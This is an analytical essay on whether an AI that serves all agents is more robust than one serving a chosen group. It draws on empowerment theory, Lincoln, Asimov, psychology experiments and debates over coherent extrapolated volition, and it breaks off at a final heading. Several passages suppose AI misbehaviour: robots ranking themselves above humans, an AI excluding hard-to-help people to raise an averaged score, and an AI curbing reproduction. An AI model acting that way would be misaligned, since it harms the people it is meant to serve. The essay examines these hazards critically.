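# The Argument That an AI Serving All Agents Is More Robust Than One Serving a Chosen Group

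## The claim and the terms it needs

AI safety is the study of how to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm, and one of its standing questions is whom such a system should serve. The usual answers are its owner, its users or humanity as a whole. A wider answer is every agent, meaning every system that acts to bring about some outcomes and not others, though writers dispute which systems qualify. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, considered this wider answer in a 2022 post, *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. Under the heading "Empower whom or what?" he asked whether an AI that seeks to empower others would work for all of humanity, and also for aliens, animals, the earth, the dead and fictional beings. He answered that it might, depending on how broadly the AI recognises agency, and added that wider conceptions of agency are "likely also more long term robust".

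Cannell gives that claim one sentence and very little support. He points to people whose "circle of empathy" includes animals, plants, imagined aliens and the earth itself, and he suggests that an AI could learn to recognise agency fairly easily. Those remarks make a wide conception look possible but give no reason to expect it to outlast a narrow one. Two other passages in the post come closer to giving a reason. Cannell writes that an AI that empowers only a few specific humans might try to end reproduction, which uses up resources, and that this tendency weakens as the target broadens. He also expects two AIs that both want to empower humanity at large to cooperate more easily than two AIs with separate masters. He doesn't develop either point into an argument that breadth is robust, so anyone who wants to test the claim has to build that argument first.

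### External empowerment

The remark about breadth is part of a larger proposal to give AI the objective of external empowerment. Empowerment is how much a being can affect its own future. An AI with this objective tries to increase the empowerment of beings other than itself. It helps them gain health, knowledge, wealth, influence and longer lives, and lets them decide what to use these for. Cannell thinks a selfish AI would need nearly the same machinery as this altruistic one. Both predict how the future might go and locate particular agents in it, but the selfish AI then scores its own prospects instead of everyone else's.

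Such an AI is attractive because it might not need to know what people value, which nobody has managed to write down. Cannell relies on instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals want many of the same means. Someone who hopes to cure malaria and someone who hopes to sail round the world both do better if they are alive, healthy and solvent, and an AI could help either of them without knowing which goal they had. So in Cannell's view, a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us."

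Cannell put "almost" in the title because people often give up options for something they want now, such as an expensive dinner, and an AI that cared only about long-run options would oppose that choice. When readers questioned him about this, he proposed that the AI learn short-term wants directly and use empowerment for the long term, which he regards as the harder part of the problem.

Cannell found that researchers at Oxford and DeepMind had already tried an early version of the idea. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) put two artificial agents, a "leader" and a helper, in a small grid world. The helper did not know the leader's goal. Its only objective was to give the leader more choice, measured in the simplest version by the number of states the leader could reach within a set number of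 steps. In one layout, the leader's reward lay behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch, and the helper learned to stand there. In another, a helper with a short planning horizon blocked the leader's way because the tunnel to the reward had few exits. In a game of tag, helpers that maximised the leader's choice protected it from chasers more successfully than agents trained directly on the leader's reward.

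Franzmeyer and colleagues base their experiments on a theorem by Turner and others, which shows that in environments with certain symmetries, most possible goals favour the action that keeps more states open. This isn't a guarantee, because a particular agent's goal may be an exception. The experiments also provide little evidence about serving all agents, since the programmers chose one leader in advance for the helpers to serve. In the game of tag, the chasers were agents too, and the helpers' only job was to frustrate them.

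### Putting a number on it

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – An Introduction*, begin with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they can tell this without imagining every dinner they might ever give. What they prefer is to be prepared. The formal measure of this preparedness comes from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, who borrowed it from the theory of communication. They treat an agent's actions as a message that it sends into the world, and its later sensor readings as the message that comes back. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

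E = max I(A; S), taken over all probability distributions p(a)

Here A is a sequence of n actions, S is the state of the sensor n steps later, and I(A; S) is their mutual information, the average number of bits of information that S gives about A. The maximum is taken over every way the agent might choose its actions, so the measure captures what the agent could do rather than what it actually does.

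Suppose a person stands in a hall with four doors, and each door reliably leads to a different room. If she picks each door with probability 1/4, anyone who later sees which room she is in learns which door she took. That gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, and no other way of choosing gives more, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If two of the doors lead to the same room, she can reach only three rooms, and her empowerment falls to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. If a machine moves her to a random room whichever door she opens, her empowerment is zero, although she still has four actions. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) restates the general rule, which it credits to Salge and colleagues, that when each action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

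*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (also 2005), considers an agent on an endless grid that can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions. It can reach 5 cells in one step and 13 in two, so its empowerment is 2.32 bits for one step and 3.70 bits for two. An immovable box lowers the empowerment of a nearby agent because it blocks some paths. A box that the agent can push and see raises empowerment, since the agent then controls the box's position as well as its own. A dead agent has zero empowerment, on the natural assumption that all its actions have the same effect.

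The original definition counts only the effects an agent can have on its own sensor readings. Cannell prefers a later version that uses states of the world instead, because an agent that scores itself by what it senses could score highly by standing in front of a mirror, where its every movement changes what it sees. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, also use future states, but they prove that an assistant maximising a person's empowerment can still prefer giving her broad influence over things irrelevant to any goal she might have to letting her attain every one of those goals. For instance, ten independent light switches give her 10 bits of empowerment and the four doors give 2, even if everything she could want is behind the doors. They compare empowerment with a rival measure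 by Heitzig and Potham, which is based on how likely a person is to attain each of her possible goals.

The measure is also harder to apply to many beings at once. The formula describes a single agent, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that it does not extend directly to several agents who affect one another. *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”*, a reply to Cannell's post, proposed a still wider target that includes ecosystems and the diversity of states in the universe. In a comment on that reply, Cannell saw promise in empowering "any/all external agency in the world", weighting each candidate by the evidence that it is an agent. He conceded that he did not yet see how to combine the interests of so many agents.

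A real AI would also have to approximate empowerment, because nobody can compute channel capacity over long horizons in a complicated world. Steven Byrnes, whose working definition of empowerment is "having lots of options in the future", objects in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* that approximations tend to diverge from true empowerment in new environments. Cannell replies that a selfish AI would face the same problem, so any AI powerful enough to worry about must have found a workable approximation. That may be right about competence, but a competent AI's approximation can still favour some beneficiaries over others, and that kind of error matters most for a claim about serving all agents.

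### Whom the AI counts

Any AI that works for others needs a recognition rule, which is a rule for deciding which beings' interests or power it must serve. The set of beings that the rule admits is its circle. "The shareholders of this company" is a recognition rule with a narrow circle, "all humans" has a wider one, and "all agents" a wider one still. Width here means how many kinds of being the circle includes, so a circle of eight billion humans is narrower than one of a few thousand humans, dolphins and machines.

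Cannell calls wide conceptions "robust" without saying what they are robust against. A recognition rule can be stable in at least three ways, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

Even when a rule's boundary is hard to reinterpret, some group may gain by moving it. If a rule serves the thousand people named on a register, even a clever official has little room to argue about who is included. But nine hundred of those people could still gain by removing the other hundred and dividing their share.

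Suppose a sailing ship needs its whole crew, and its rule is to feed those who can work the ship. Nobody aboard gains by excluding a shipmate, so the crew has no motive to move the boundary of the group it feeds. But a sailor who breaks both arms still falls outside that boundary under the same rule, because he can no longer work.

Membership can also be lasting even when anyone can reinterpret the group's boundary. Suppose a town promises to look after everyone who has ever been its friend. Later illness, poverty or defeat cannot undo a past friendship, so none of them can end a person's membership. But a council short of money can dispute who counts as having been a friend. "All agents" may well resemble this promise. A human who loses wealth or influence is still an agent, but "agent" is a much looser word than "shareholder".

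Cannell's use of "robust" elsewhere in the post suggests that he had lasting membership in mind. He calls empowerment the only objective that is robust in the long term, because the values that depart most from it are the ones most likely to drift as humans become posthuman. An objective is robust in this sense if it still fits its beneficiaries after they change. Applied to the recognition rule, this would mean that "biological humans" may fail to cover people who have moved their minds into computers, while "agents" would still cover them. The post does not discuss whether anyone would gain by changing whom the rule covers.

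*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) uses "robust" in another sense. It argues that preserving people's long-term agency may be a more robust standard for safe AI than doing what people intend, because an AI can reshape intentions. In the paper's simulations, an AI changed human values drastically even when its influence was one or two orders of magnitude weaker than other influences. The paper only compares things an AI might protect in humans, so its result doesn't support widening the group an AI serves beyond humanity.

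### The argument, step by step

Cannell's sentence does not include the reasoning behind it. What follows is one possible reconstruction, and he should not be held to its details.

1. Narrow recognition rules invite self-serving redefinition: whoever applies the rule can gain by changing or reinterpreting who belongs to the chosen group.
2. Wide rules invite it less, because they leave fewer beings outside and give less cover to anyone who wants to push others out.
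3. Power shifts. Those who are strongest when the rule takes effect may later be weak, and a wide rule still covers them.
4. A designer who cannot foresee these shifts, or who will one day apply the rule, should therefore choose the wide rule.

The two premises about redefinition concern the motives of whoever applies the rule and how much room its wording leaves them to reinterpret it. Both are claims about behaviour, so historical or experimental evidence could count against them. A rule's width alone does not make them true, because a wide rule that relies on a vague word might leave more room for abuse than a narrow rule that relies on a precise one.

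"Serve all humans, always" is narrower than "serve all agents", but it would also cover humans who had lost their power, as long as the AI kept following it. A shift in power therefore favours the wider rule only under some further condition. Humanity's descendants might no longer count as "human", as in Cannell's posthuman future, or the AIs that come to hold power might choose their own rules and be more willing to keep one that also covers them. Much of the argument's appeal as a safeguard for humans depends on the second possibility, which is a guess about how such AIs would behave.

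The conclusion also assumes that the benefits of serving more agents are at least as great as the drawbacks. An owner who has to share an AI's help with every agent on earth might get very little of it, and might reasonably prefer a less robust rule that serves him well.

None of this settles who deserves to be served. Robustness concerns how a rule will fare, which can differ from whether it is morally right. A rule to serve only one royal house, as listed in a sealed genealogy, might last for centuries and still be unjust. Someone who believes that only humans matter morally could still support a wide rule as insurance for humans. Someone who believes that every creature capable of suffering matters could find a rule to serve "all agents" durable but object to whom it covers, because Cannell counts corporations and other organisations as agents, and corporations feel nothing.

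## How narrow membership rules are redefined by those who apply them

The argument for a wide recognition rule starts from the suspicion that whoever applies a narrow rule will bend it for gain. Suppose a village in a dry valley shares one reservoir, and its rule is that water goes to the households that keep up the channels. A committee of farmers decides who qualifies, and any water it refuses one household goes to the others, including the committee members' own. One dry summer the committee decides that a widow has not kept up the channels, because she sent her nephew to dig in her place. From then on, keeping up the channels means digging in person. The next summer the committee needs no new reason to refuse water to an old man who has paid for the gravel for decades.

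Four conditions make this slide possible. The rule excludes some households. Its wording is open to interpretation, since people can maintain a channel by digging, paying or sending someone. The interpreters gain from a strict reading, and each exclusion sets a precedent they can use against the next household.

In a wet year, the committee would gain nothing by cutting off the widow. If the rule had listed the houses by name, the committee would have had to remove hers publicly. Judges from another valley, with no fields downstream, would have had no reason to read the rule strictly. So this kind of redefinition depends on vague wording and on what the judges stand to gain, and both can vary without the rule becoming broader or narrower.

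### Lincoln's three reasons

In *Notes Regarding Slavery*, a single handwritten page, Abraham Lincoln examined the reasons a slaveholder might give for excluding others. Two of his biographers tentatively dated it to 1 July 1854. The editors of his papers keep that date only because they have no evidence for another, though they think he almost certainly wrote it after that year's Kansas-Nebraska Act, which repealed an earlier limit on the spread of slavery.

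In a fragment on slavery, Lincoln imagines a man, A, who believes he can prove that he has a right to enslave B. Lincoln asks why B may not "snatch the same argument" and use it to enslave A. He then considers three possible proofs. If A claims the right because his skin is lighter, he must be a slave to the first man he meets whose skin is lighter still. If A then says he meant intellect, he must be a slave to the first man he meets who is cleverer than he is. If A says the right comes from his interest, anyone who can make it his own interest to enslave A may do so.

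The three reasons for enslaving someone, colour, intellect and interest, fail in slightly different ways. Colour and intellect rank people, so among a thousand people with no two ranked equally, 999 have somebody above them, and only the person at the top can use the rule without being exposed to it. Interest involves no ranking and would let A and B enslave each other at the same time, so it protects no one. It also leaves each decision to the person who profits from it.

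A slaveholder could answer that he meant a category, not a shade of colour, so every white man is free even if his neighbour is paler. Lincoln's notes do not address this reply, which does block the argument about lighter skin. But someone must then decide who is white, and people near the edge of the category depend on that person's judgement, just as the widow depends on the committee's.

Even where the argument works, it shows only what A must accept to be consistent with the reason he gave, not that anyone will act on it. Slaveholders lived for generations among paler and cleverer neighbours without becoming their property, because the law and their own power protected them. Showing that narrow rules get narrower in practice requires evidence about how people behave.

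Lincoln made a prediction of that kind in his *Letter to Joshua Speed* of August 1855. He expected that if the Know-Nothings, a party hostile to immigrants and Catholics, took control, the nation's founding principle would read "all men are created equal, except negroes, and foreigners, and Catholics". This is the last condition in the reservoir example, where one exception makes the next easier to add. The Know-Nothings never won national power, so his prediction was never tested. The principle he expected them to narrow was also a universal one.

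In another manuscript, *Fragment on Slavery II*, Lincoln blames the interpreter. He calls the wrong of slavery so plain that even an ant feels it, since an ant will furiously defend the crumb it has dragged home. Although writers had filled many volumes defending slavery, he thinks nobody mistakes that wrong "except in a plainly selfish way". If he is right, clearer wording would not have helped much, because slavery's defenders already understood what they were denying.

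### Two sets of robots

In Isaac Asimov's science fiction, robots must not harm human beings and must obey them unless obeying would cause such harm. Their recognition rule is "human being". This rule fails in two of his works, for different reasons.

In "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), a company wants to sell robots on Earth, where they would meet children, fools and criminals as well as sensible adults. It cannot have them obey everyone equally, so it builds robots that can judge whose orders deserve more weight. They learn to judge by mind, character and knowledge, regardless of outward form. Later, while two of them are in storage, one asks the other which reasoning being it has met is the fittest by these standards, and the other answers, "You." They conclude that they are human beings in the sense that matters, and that they take priority over humans of flesh and blood.

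This is Lincoln's argument about intellect, with a machine in place of the cleverer man. The company needed a reason for its robots to disregard a fool, and the robots found that it also allowed them to disregard the company. But the robots widen the group to include themselves, and the harm comes from how they rank its members. A rule to serve all agents would have included the robots from the start, and if it had kept the same ranking, the humans would have ended up in the same position.

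In *Robots and Empire* (1985), the people of the planet Solaria seem to have gone, leaving behind robots that attack visitors. The robots are still forbidden to harm human beings, but their makers have taught them that only someone who speaks with a Solarian accent is human. A visitor born on Solaria can command them because she has the accent, but they do not treat her companions as human.

The Solarian robots apply a precise test faithfully and gain nothing by doing so. The Solarians made the self-serving choice earlier, when they picked a test that they would pass and strangers would fail. The precise wording therefore only moved the temptation from those who apply the rule to those who write it. The test would also fail a child of Solarian parents who grew up and learned to speak on another planet.

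Asimov could make his robots conclude whatever the plot required, so neither work shows how likely a real machine is to reason this way. They are more useful for distinguishing two faults. A membership test can be vague and applied by someone with a stake in the result, or it can be clear but written by someone with such a stake. A designer who guards against one fault may still face the other.

### Experiments on denying minds

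Most people who eat meat also dislike hurting animals. They can ease that conflict by believing that the animals they eat had little capacity for thought or feeling. *Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people do this. Many people treat having a mind as a reason to give a being moral consideration, so "beings with minds" works as a rough rule for deciding who receives it, and meat eaters have a stake in how that rule is applied.

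Researchers first asked 71 psychology students at an Australian university to rate 32 animals, from gorillas to houseflies, on ten mental capacities such as pain, memory and planning. After excluding eight vegetarians, they found that the students were more willing to eat animals they credited with less mind (a correlation of –0.42 across the animals). The students also thought it more wrong to eat animals they credited with more mind (0.80). This pattern fits motivated denial, but it could also arise because people avoid eating animals they already believe have minds.

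Bastian and colleagues showed 66 meat eaters pictures of a cow and a sheep standing in grass. The researchers told them that one animal would move to another paddock to graze with others, and that the other would go to an abattoir, where workers would kill and butcher it for supermarkets. The participants rated each animal on fifteen mental capacities, using a scale from 1 to 7, and attributed slightly less mental capacity to the one bound for slaughter.

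A further experiment varied what the participants expected to eat. The researchers recruited 128 students, eight of whom left because they did not want to eat meat. The remaining 120 first rated a cow or a sheep, then wrote an essay about how meat reaches the shelves, with a bowl of apples and a plate of roast beef or lamb in front of them. Half expected to taste the meat and half an apple. While the experimenters fetched plates and cutlery, everyone rated a second animal. The ratings fell among those who expected to eat meat and hardly changed among those who expected an apple.

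| Experiment and participants | Rating when the animal was not for food, or before the essay | Rating when the animal was for food, or after the essay | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastian and colleagues: meat eaters told of slaughter | 4.30 | 4.08 | –0.22 |
| Bastian and colleagues: vegetarians told of slaughter | 5.06 | 5.07 | +0.01 |
| Bastian and colleagues: about to taste meat | 4.31 | 4.03 | –0.28 |
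| Bastian and colleagues: about to taste an apple | 4.40 | 4.38 | –0.02 |
| Jacobs and colleagues: meat eaters told of slaughter | 4.81 | 4.66 | –0.15 |

The last row of the table comes from a much larger replication. In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (2024), Jacobs, Wang and colleagues repeated the survey of animals and the slaughter experiment with 959 American meat eaters. They published their plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results. The survey gave nearly the same correlations as the original. In the slaughter experiment, the effect was 0.30 standard deviations, compared with 0.40 in the original. *Who Denies Animal Mind in Response to the Meat Paradox?* (2024) also describes extensions of the original work as broadly consistent with it.

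In both the slaughter experiment and its replication, participants always read about the grazing animal first and the doomed animal second, so some of the fall in ratings could come from tiredness or boredom with a long list of questions. Two other results make this less likely. The students who expected an apple also rated animals twice, and their ratings stayed level, as did those of 57 vegetarians who took the slaughter test. But Bastian and colleagues recruited the vegetarians separately, near a vegetarian restaurant, and warn against comparing them directly with the meat eaters. Urban, Beran and colleagues (2022), in *Don't mind meat (replication of Study 2 from Bastian et al., 2012)*, registered a plan to test whether the effect is stronger in people who eat meat, as we would expect if self-interest causes it.

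The tasting experiment gives the best evidence that a personal stake changes the judgement, because both groups had thought about where meat comes from but only one was about to eat it. Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat that experiment. Its evidence about feelings is weaker than its evidence about ratings. Those who expected meat did not report significantly more unpleasant emotion than those who expected an apple, although people who lowered their ratings more tended to feel slightly better. The idea that they lowered their ratings in order to feel better is inferred from that pattern.

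The effects are also small. After a fall of 0.28 on a seven-point scale, people still credit a cow with much the same mind. The fall would change the cow's standing only under a rule whose threshold lay between the two ratings, at 4.2 for example, and the cow would then lose its standing entirely. Shifts of this size therefore pose little risk except to beings close to a threshold, which could be excluded.

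The gap between vegetarians and meat eaters is larger, about three quarters of a point even for the grazing animal. A lifetime of eating meat may have lowered the meat eaters' estimates, or people who see more mind in animals may be more likely to stop eating them. Some of the replication's figures fit the second explanation poorly. When Jacobs and colleagues compared people instead of animals, those who credited animals with more mind were barely less willing to eat them (–0.06). But the sample contained no vegetarians, so Jacobs and colleagues could not show why some people had given up meat altogether.

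An earlier experiment comes closest to testing whether one exclusion leads to another. Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, gave people either dried beef or dried nuts to eat and then asked about their concern for animals. Those who had eaten beef gave a cow lower moral status and also felt less obligation to show moral concern for animals in general. This does not show that one exclusion leads to another, because nobody checked whether the weaker concern lasted or led anyone to treat another animal worse.

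Self-interest can also lead people to include more animals. Bastian and colleagues cite research in which people who felt they needed company saw more mind in animals. A lonely man may count his dog as a member merely out of self-interest, the same motive that leads people to exclude cows.

### When helplessness is unpleasant to think about

An AI has no desire to eat meat, but a commenter on Cannell's post described another way it might gain from excluding someone. Learning that someone is helpless can be unpleasant, and people can relieve that discomfort by helping, by not thinking about the person, or by deciding that the person isn't one of those they care about. The commenter did not see how to train an AI to reliably choose to help.

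A badly designed score can give an AI a reason to drop someone from its group even if the AI feels no distress. Suppose an AI serves three people whose empowerment is 5, 5 and 1 bits, and it tries to raise the average, which is about 3.7. Working hard to bring the weakest person up to 2 bits would raise the average to 4, but ceasing to count her would raise it to 5 at once. An AI that tried to raise the total would have no such reason to drop her, because doing so would lower the total from 11 to 10. The incentive comes from averaging, and it would be just as strong in a group of three billion.

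An AI that firmly cares about all three people would not want to drop anyone, just as a father who wants his children fed would not disown one to have fewer to feed. The risk of dropping someone is greater if the AI has to keep estimating who belongs, because a biased estimate can then improve its score without the AI seeing this as a change of goal.

Cannell replied to the commenter that his post did not claim the training method would work. He agreed that pointing an AI at the right target is a fundamental problem, but argued, as he does about approximating empowerment, that a selfish AI would face it too. This answers only part of the worry, because an AI that works for others can avoid a great deal of work by overlooking those who are hardest to help. A selfish AI must also identify the being it serves, but that being is itself, so it gains nothing by leaving itself out.

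### A list of names

A designer could try to remove the need for interpretation by giving the AI a list of named people and telling it to serve only them. The AI would then not have to judge whether a being has enough of a mind or counts as an agent.

Cannell remarks that an AI serving a few specific humans might try to end reproduction. This could happen even if the AI applied its narrow list exactly as written, because future children would not be on the list and would use food, land and energy that could go to the people who are.

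This could be a reason to prefer wide rules even if interpreters aren't selfish. But the problem seems to be more that the list is closed than that it is short. A list of all eight billion people alive today would exclude every child born tomorrow, while a rule covering "the members of this one family, including those yet to be born" would apply to very few people and still include each new child. A broad target doesn't fully solve the problem either, since Cannell finds it plausible that an AI empowering humans in general would aim for people to move into computers and for the biological population to shrink.

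There are also reasons to doubt that the AI would go so far. Many people on the list would want children, and taking away that choice would reduce what they can do with their lives. Cannell notes that children usually side with their parents and can help them live longer, so an AI might keep children around for the parents' sake. The children would still be poorly protected, because their safety would depend on whether keeping them suited the people on the list.

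A list of names does not remove every question of interpretation either. Cannell expects that people will eventually run as software, which can be copied. If a woman on the list makes two copies of herself, her name no longer settles who she is, and the AI must decide whether it now serves one person, two or three. The other members have a stake in the answer, because each extra copy would add a claim on the AI's help.

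### Whether narrowness is to blame

None of these experiments compared a narrow rule with a wide one. The researchers kept the standard the same and changed either the animal's fate or the participant's food. That standard was also wide, since "beings with minds" could include cows, sheep and perhaps snails. Participants bent a wide rule with a vague boundary to suit their own interests, so these results are hard to use as an argument against narrow rules.

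The meat eaters would not have needed to reinterpret the rule "only humans count." It already excludes cows, so they could have eaten the cow without lowering their opinion of its mind. That makes the narrow rule more stable in this case, though the cow is treated no better.

A fair test would have to vary the width of the rule separately from the judge's interest in excluding people. Volunteers might do some work together, then have one of them act as judge and divide a sum of money. In some groups the rule would pay the blue team, and in others everyone who took part. Half the judges would keep whatever they withheld, and the other half would receive a flat fee. The experimenters would make both rules equally vague and count how many rightful members each judge turned away. If narrow rules are worse in themselves, judges should turn away more people under the blue-team rule even when they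 are paid the same way. If self-interest is the whole cause, judges on a flat fee should turn away hardly anyone under either rule.

There is still a sensible argument that the blue-team rule would do worse. Everyone already accepts that the red team will go unpaid, so the judge only has to claim that somebody belongs to it. Under the rule that pays everyone who took part, he would have to deny that a person who plainly took part had done so. But that advantage depends on how obvious it is who took part. If the rule paid everyone who "really contributed", a judge who kept the leftover money could turn people away without mentioning teams.

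A designer who accepts the evidence about judges with a stake in the outcome can act on it however many agents the AI serves, by making sure that the system deciding who belongs gains nothing from excluding anyone. The village could do this by sending the widow's share of the reservoir water to another valley whenever the committee decided against her.

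## Where a boundary can be held: the builders, humanity, sentient beings or all agents

Even an impartial committee needs a boundary to apply, and people on either side may keep pressing to move it. Two farmers who quarrel over a pasture might settle on the stream that crosses it, even if it doesn't divide the grass fairly. If one farmer later asks for ten metres of the far bank, the other can expect him to ask for twenty the next year, because nothing marks ten metres as the place to stop. People can agree on a boundary like the stream and hold it because it is more obvious than those near it. Writers on AI often call this a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without talking to each other.

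An AI's designers could draw the boundary of whom it serves around themselves, humanity, every being that can feel, or every agent. Some of the best-known arguments about whom an AI should serve suggest that width alone doesn't make these boundaries robust, because they don't generally get harder to move as they widen.

### Everyone alive today

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, proposed that a very advanced AI carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want if they knew more and reasoned better. The entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the fridge holds only lemonade. You bring her the lemonade because you expect she would want it if she knew what was in the fridge.

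An AI following coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would work out what every living human would want if they knew everything the AI knows, had time to consider every argument and fully understood themselves. It would act only where most of them would agree. They would presumably all want to survive but disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI would protect their lives and let them choose their own toppings.

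CEV is far more demanding for an AI than external empowerment, because the AI has to model what people want. But both need a recognition rule, and CEV's is "all existing humans". One argument for this rule is that people could agree on it. If Alice wants the AI to follow her own extrapolated volition and Bob wants it to follow his, neither can win Carol over by appealing to fairness. Alice would have to persuade Carol that Alice's improved wishes will be closer to Carol's than Bob's will. Arbital suggests they might as well include everyone at that point. Agreement is also easier because nobody yet knows what CEV would produce, just as two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree to settle it by experiment.

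The rule is also meant to reduce what Arbital calls moral hazard, the temptation for builders to favour themselves. Giving everyone equal weight leaves the builders less to decide, but they are tempted again if they can look at the AI's plan before it acts. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build such an AI, look at its plan and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. If they override the plan, they impose their own values, but if they refuse to look, a programming mistake could destroy them. One compromise is to let a single volunteer see the plan and answer only yes or no, perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no. The other builders then learn nothing that would help them steer the AI.

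Even a yes-or-no answer gives dishonest builders some control if they can keep trying. If each new design had an independent one-in-ten chance of producing a plan that favoured them, three attempts would give them about a 27 per cent chance of getting one, and twelve would give them about 72 per cent. So a universal rule restrains the builders only if something also limits how often they can start again.

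Arbital also treats people somewhat unequally. It includes everyone alive, but suggests giving only the project's contributors a veto, exercised by their extrapolated volition, to guard against a majority that would gladly harm others. If they reject the plan, the AI recalculates without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power, and the contributors vote again. After a second rejection, the AI shuts down.

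### The builders alone

The contributors could go further and have the AI serve only themselves. This group is small, but its boundary isn't especially clear. In one of Arbital's examples, Fred pays for the AI, Grace builds it and Evelyn decides not to oppose it, and it is hard to say whether Evelyn has contributed. Arbital would weight contributors by some mix of what they achieved, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, and how much of what was possible they did. Grace can argue for whichever measure favors her, since any reduction in Fred's weight increases hers. A list of names would settle who counts as a contributor, but whoever kept the list could still take people off it.

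Billions of people outside this circle would also have reason to object. In an online debate about CEV, one participant pointed out that the builders don't need public support if they can work in secret. A circle like this might last, but only because nobody outside knew about it in time to challenge it.

A commenter on the Arbital page listed alternatives to giving every living person equal weight. A rich person could propose weighting people by their present influence, a traditionalist could include everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children could include future generations. The commenter added that equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved. If the aim is to avoid conflict, it might be more natural to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to break the agreement.

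Arbital leaves out the dead because they take no part in current politics. The physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us" if the AI leaves him out. But infants and uncontacted tribes can't rebuke anyone either, and Arbital includes them. It says that ignoring them would be unkind, they will live in the future the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence, and including them keeps the boundary simple. Kindness would also favour including many animals, and the recently dead have relatives too, so simplicity seems to be much of the reason for drawing the boundary there.

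### Nobel laureates

One critic of CEV proposed starting with a small, distinguished group that people might also find obvious. When asked to name one quickly, the critic thought of Nobel Prize winners and expected others to do the same. It would be hard to record the brains of seven billion people, and some would refuse. A smaller group with similar values might give a clearer answer, and people who devote their lives to science might be more likely than average to have decent values. The critic thought that losing a say in the process mattered very little compared with the happiness and suffering at stake, and that even an ordinary person might prefer what the laureates' improved selves would choose.

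Others replied that the prize mostly rewards cleverness, and that CEV already asks what people would want if they were cleverer. They saw little reason to think that great scientists are unusually kind. The laureates also tend to have similar backgrounds, and some may have large egos. If seven billion brains are too many, the builders could choose people by lottery, which would give everyone the same chance of selection and avoid arguments about who is most distinguished.

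A list of laureates is precise, but the choice of that list is easy to dispute. Mathematicians could ask why their field is left out. The critic had already suggested excluding Peace Prize winners before anyone else commented on the list. Until the AI started work, the prize committees would also be deciding who would guide it, which would give many people a strong reason to influence those committees.

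### Every being that can feel

Adrià Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* proposes a "sentientist" version of CEV. It would extrapolate the volition of every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences. That includes humans, many other animals and perhaps digital minds, once they exist. Moret thinks designers can't leave the AI to decide whose wishes count, because that has to be settled before the AI can work out what those wishes are.

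Arbital prefers to let humans decide about animals later. Including mammals from the start might lock in a mistake, and an improved squirrel might want something very strange. If animals ought to count, people's improved selves can decide to protect them, and those who care most can use their share of influence to do so. Arbital admits that the first two of these arguments would work just as well for builders who included only themselves. Those builders could also call it a mistake to include everyone too early, and promise to include others later if that turned out to be right.

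Moret makes a similar point by imagining one AI that consults only the chief executive of the company that built it, and another that consults only men. The executive might decide on reflection to treat everyone equally, but most people would not accept that possibility as a safeguard. He thinks animals would have an even weaker safeguard, because humans tend to care less about other species than about each other, and he cites factory farming as part of his evidence.

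A men-only circle would have about four billion members and a fairly clear edge, but it would be an unstable place to stop because women would reject it and have the power to resist it. Arbital's third argument for leaving out mammals relies on their lack of such power. Mammals don't sponsor the project, can't stop it and won't get angry with people who seem to be taking over the world.

In another online discussion, a defender of CEV said more bluntly that humans are included because they are the coalition that controls what future AIs will care about, and they need one another's cooperation. The defender treated concern for animals as a separate matter, since the extrapolated volition of anyone who cares about animals will include that concern. An opponent replied that real bargaining would give heads of state and employees of AI companies much more weight than everyone else. The defender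 still favoured equal weight, arguing that almost any reasonable division would be far better than a race for control and that people can coordinate more easily on a simple rule.

If that defence is right, the boundary is only as stable as the balance of power behind it. The defender acknowledged that the coalition might come to include powerful AIs. Moret points out that people choosing a circle long ago by what was then socially acceptable would have left out many powerless humans. He would rather designers consider the moral reasons for including each kind of being. He also rejects simplicity as a reason to stop at humanity, since consulting one person would be simpler. That is a good reply on the moral question, but a one-person circle would satisfy hardly anyone else, so it couldn't replace the human circle as a point of agreement.

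Moret's main concern is to prevent suffering on a vast scale, but his test may also be hard to manipulate. Suppose a fish farmer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that fish can feel. If a rule counts only beings that are more likely than not to feel, he can exclude fish by talking himself down to 45 per cent. If the rule excludes only beings with less than a 1 per cent chance, he has to talk himself down much further. But people would then argue about insects and simple programs, and someone would have to choose the 1 per cent threshold.

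Moret doubts that designers should always attempt his version, even if it would be better when it worked. Where some decision-makers strongly prefer an AI that serves only humans, pushing for a wider scope might provoke a backlash that leaves animals worse off. A small error in the wider version could also do great harm, for instance if an AI created huge numbers of digital minds and failed to notice that they were suffering.

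### The line around humanity

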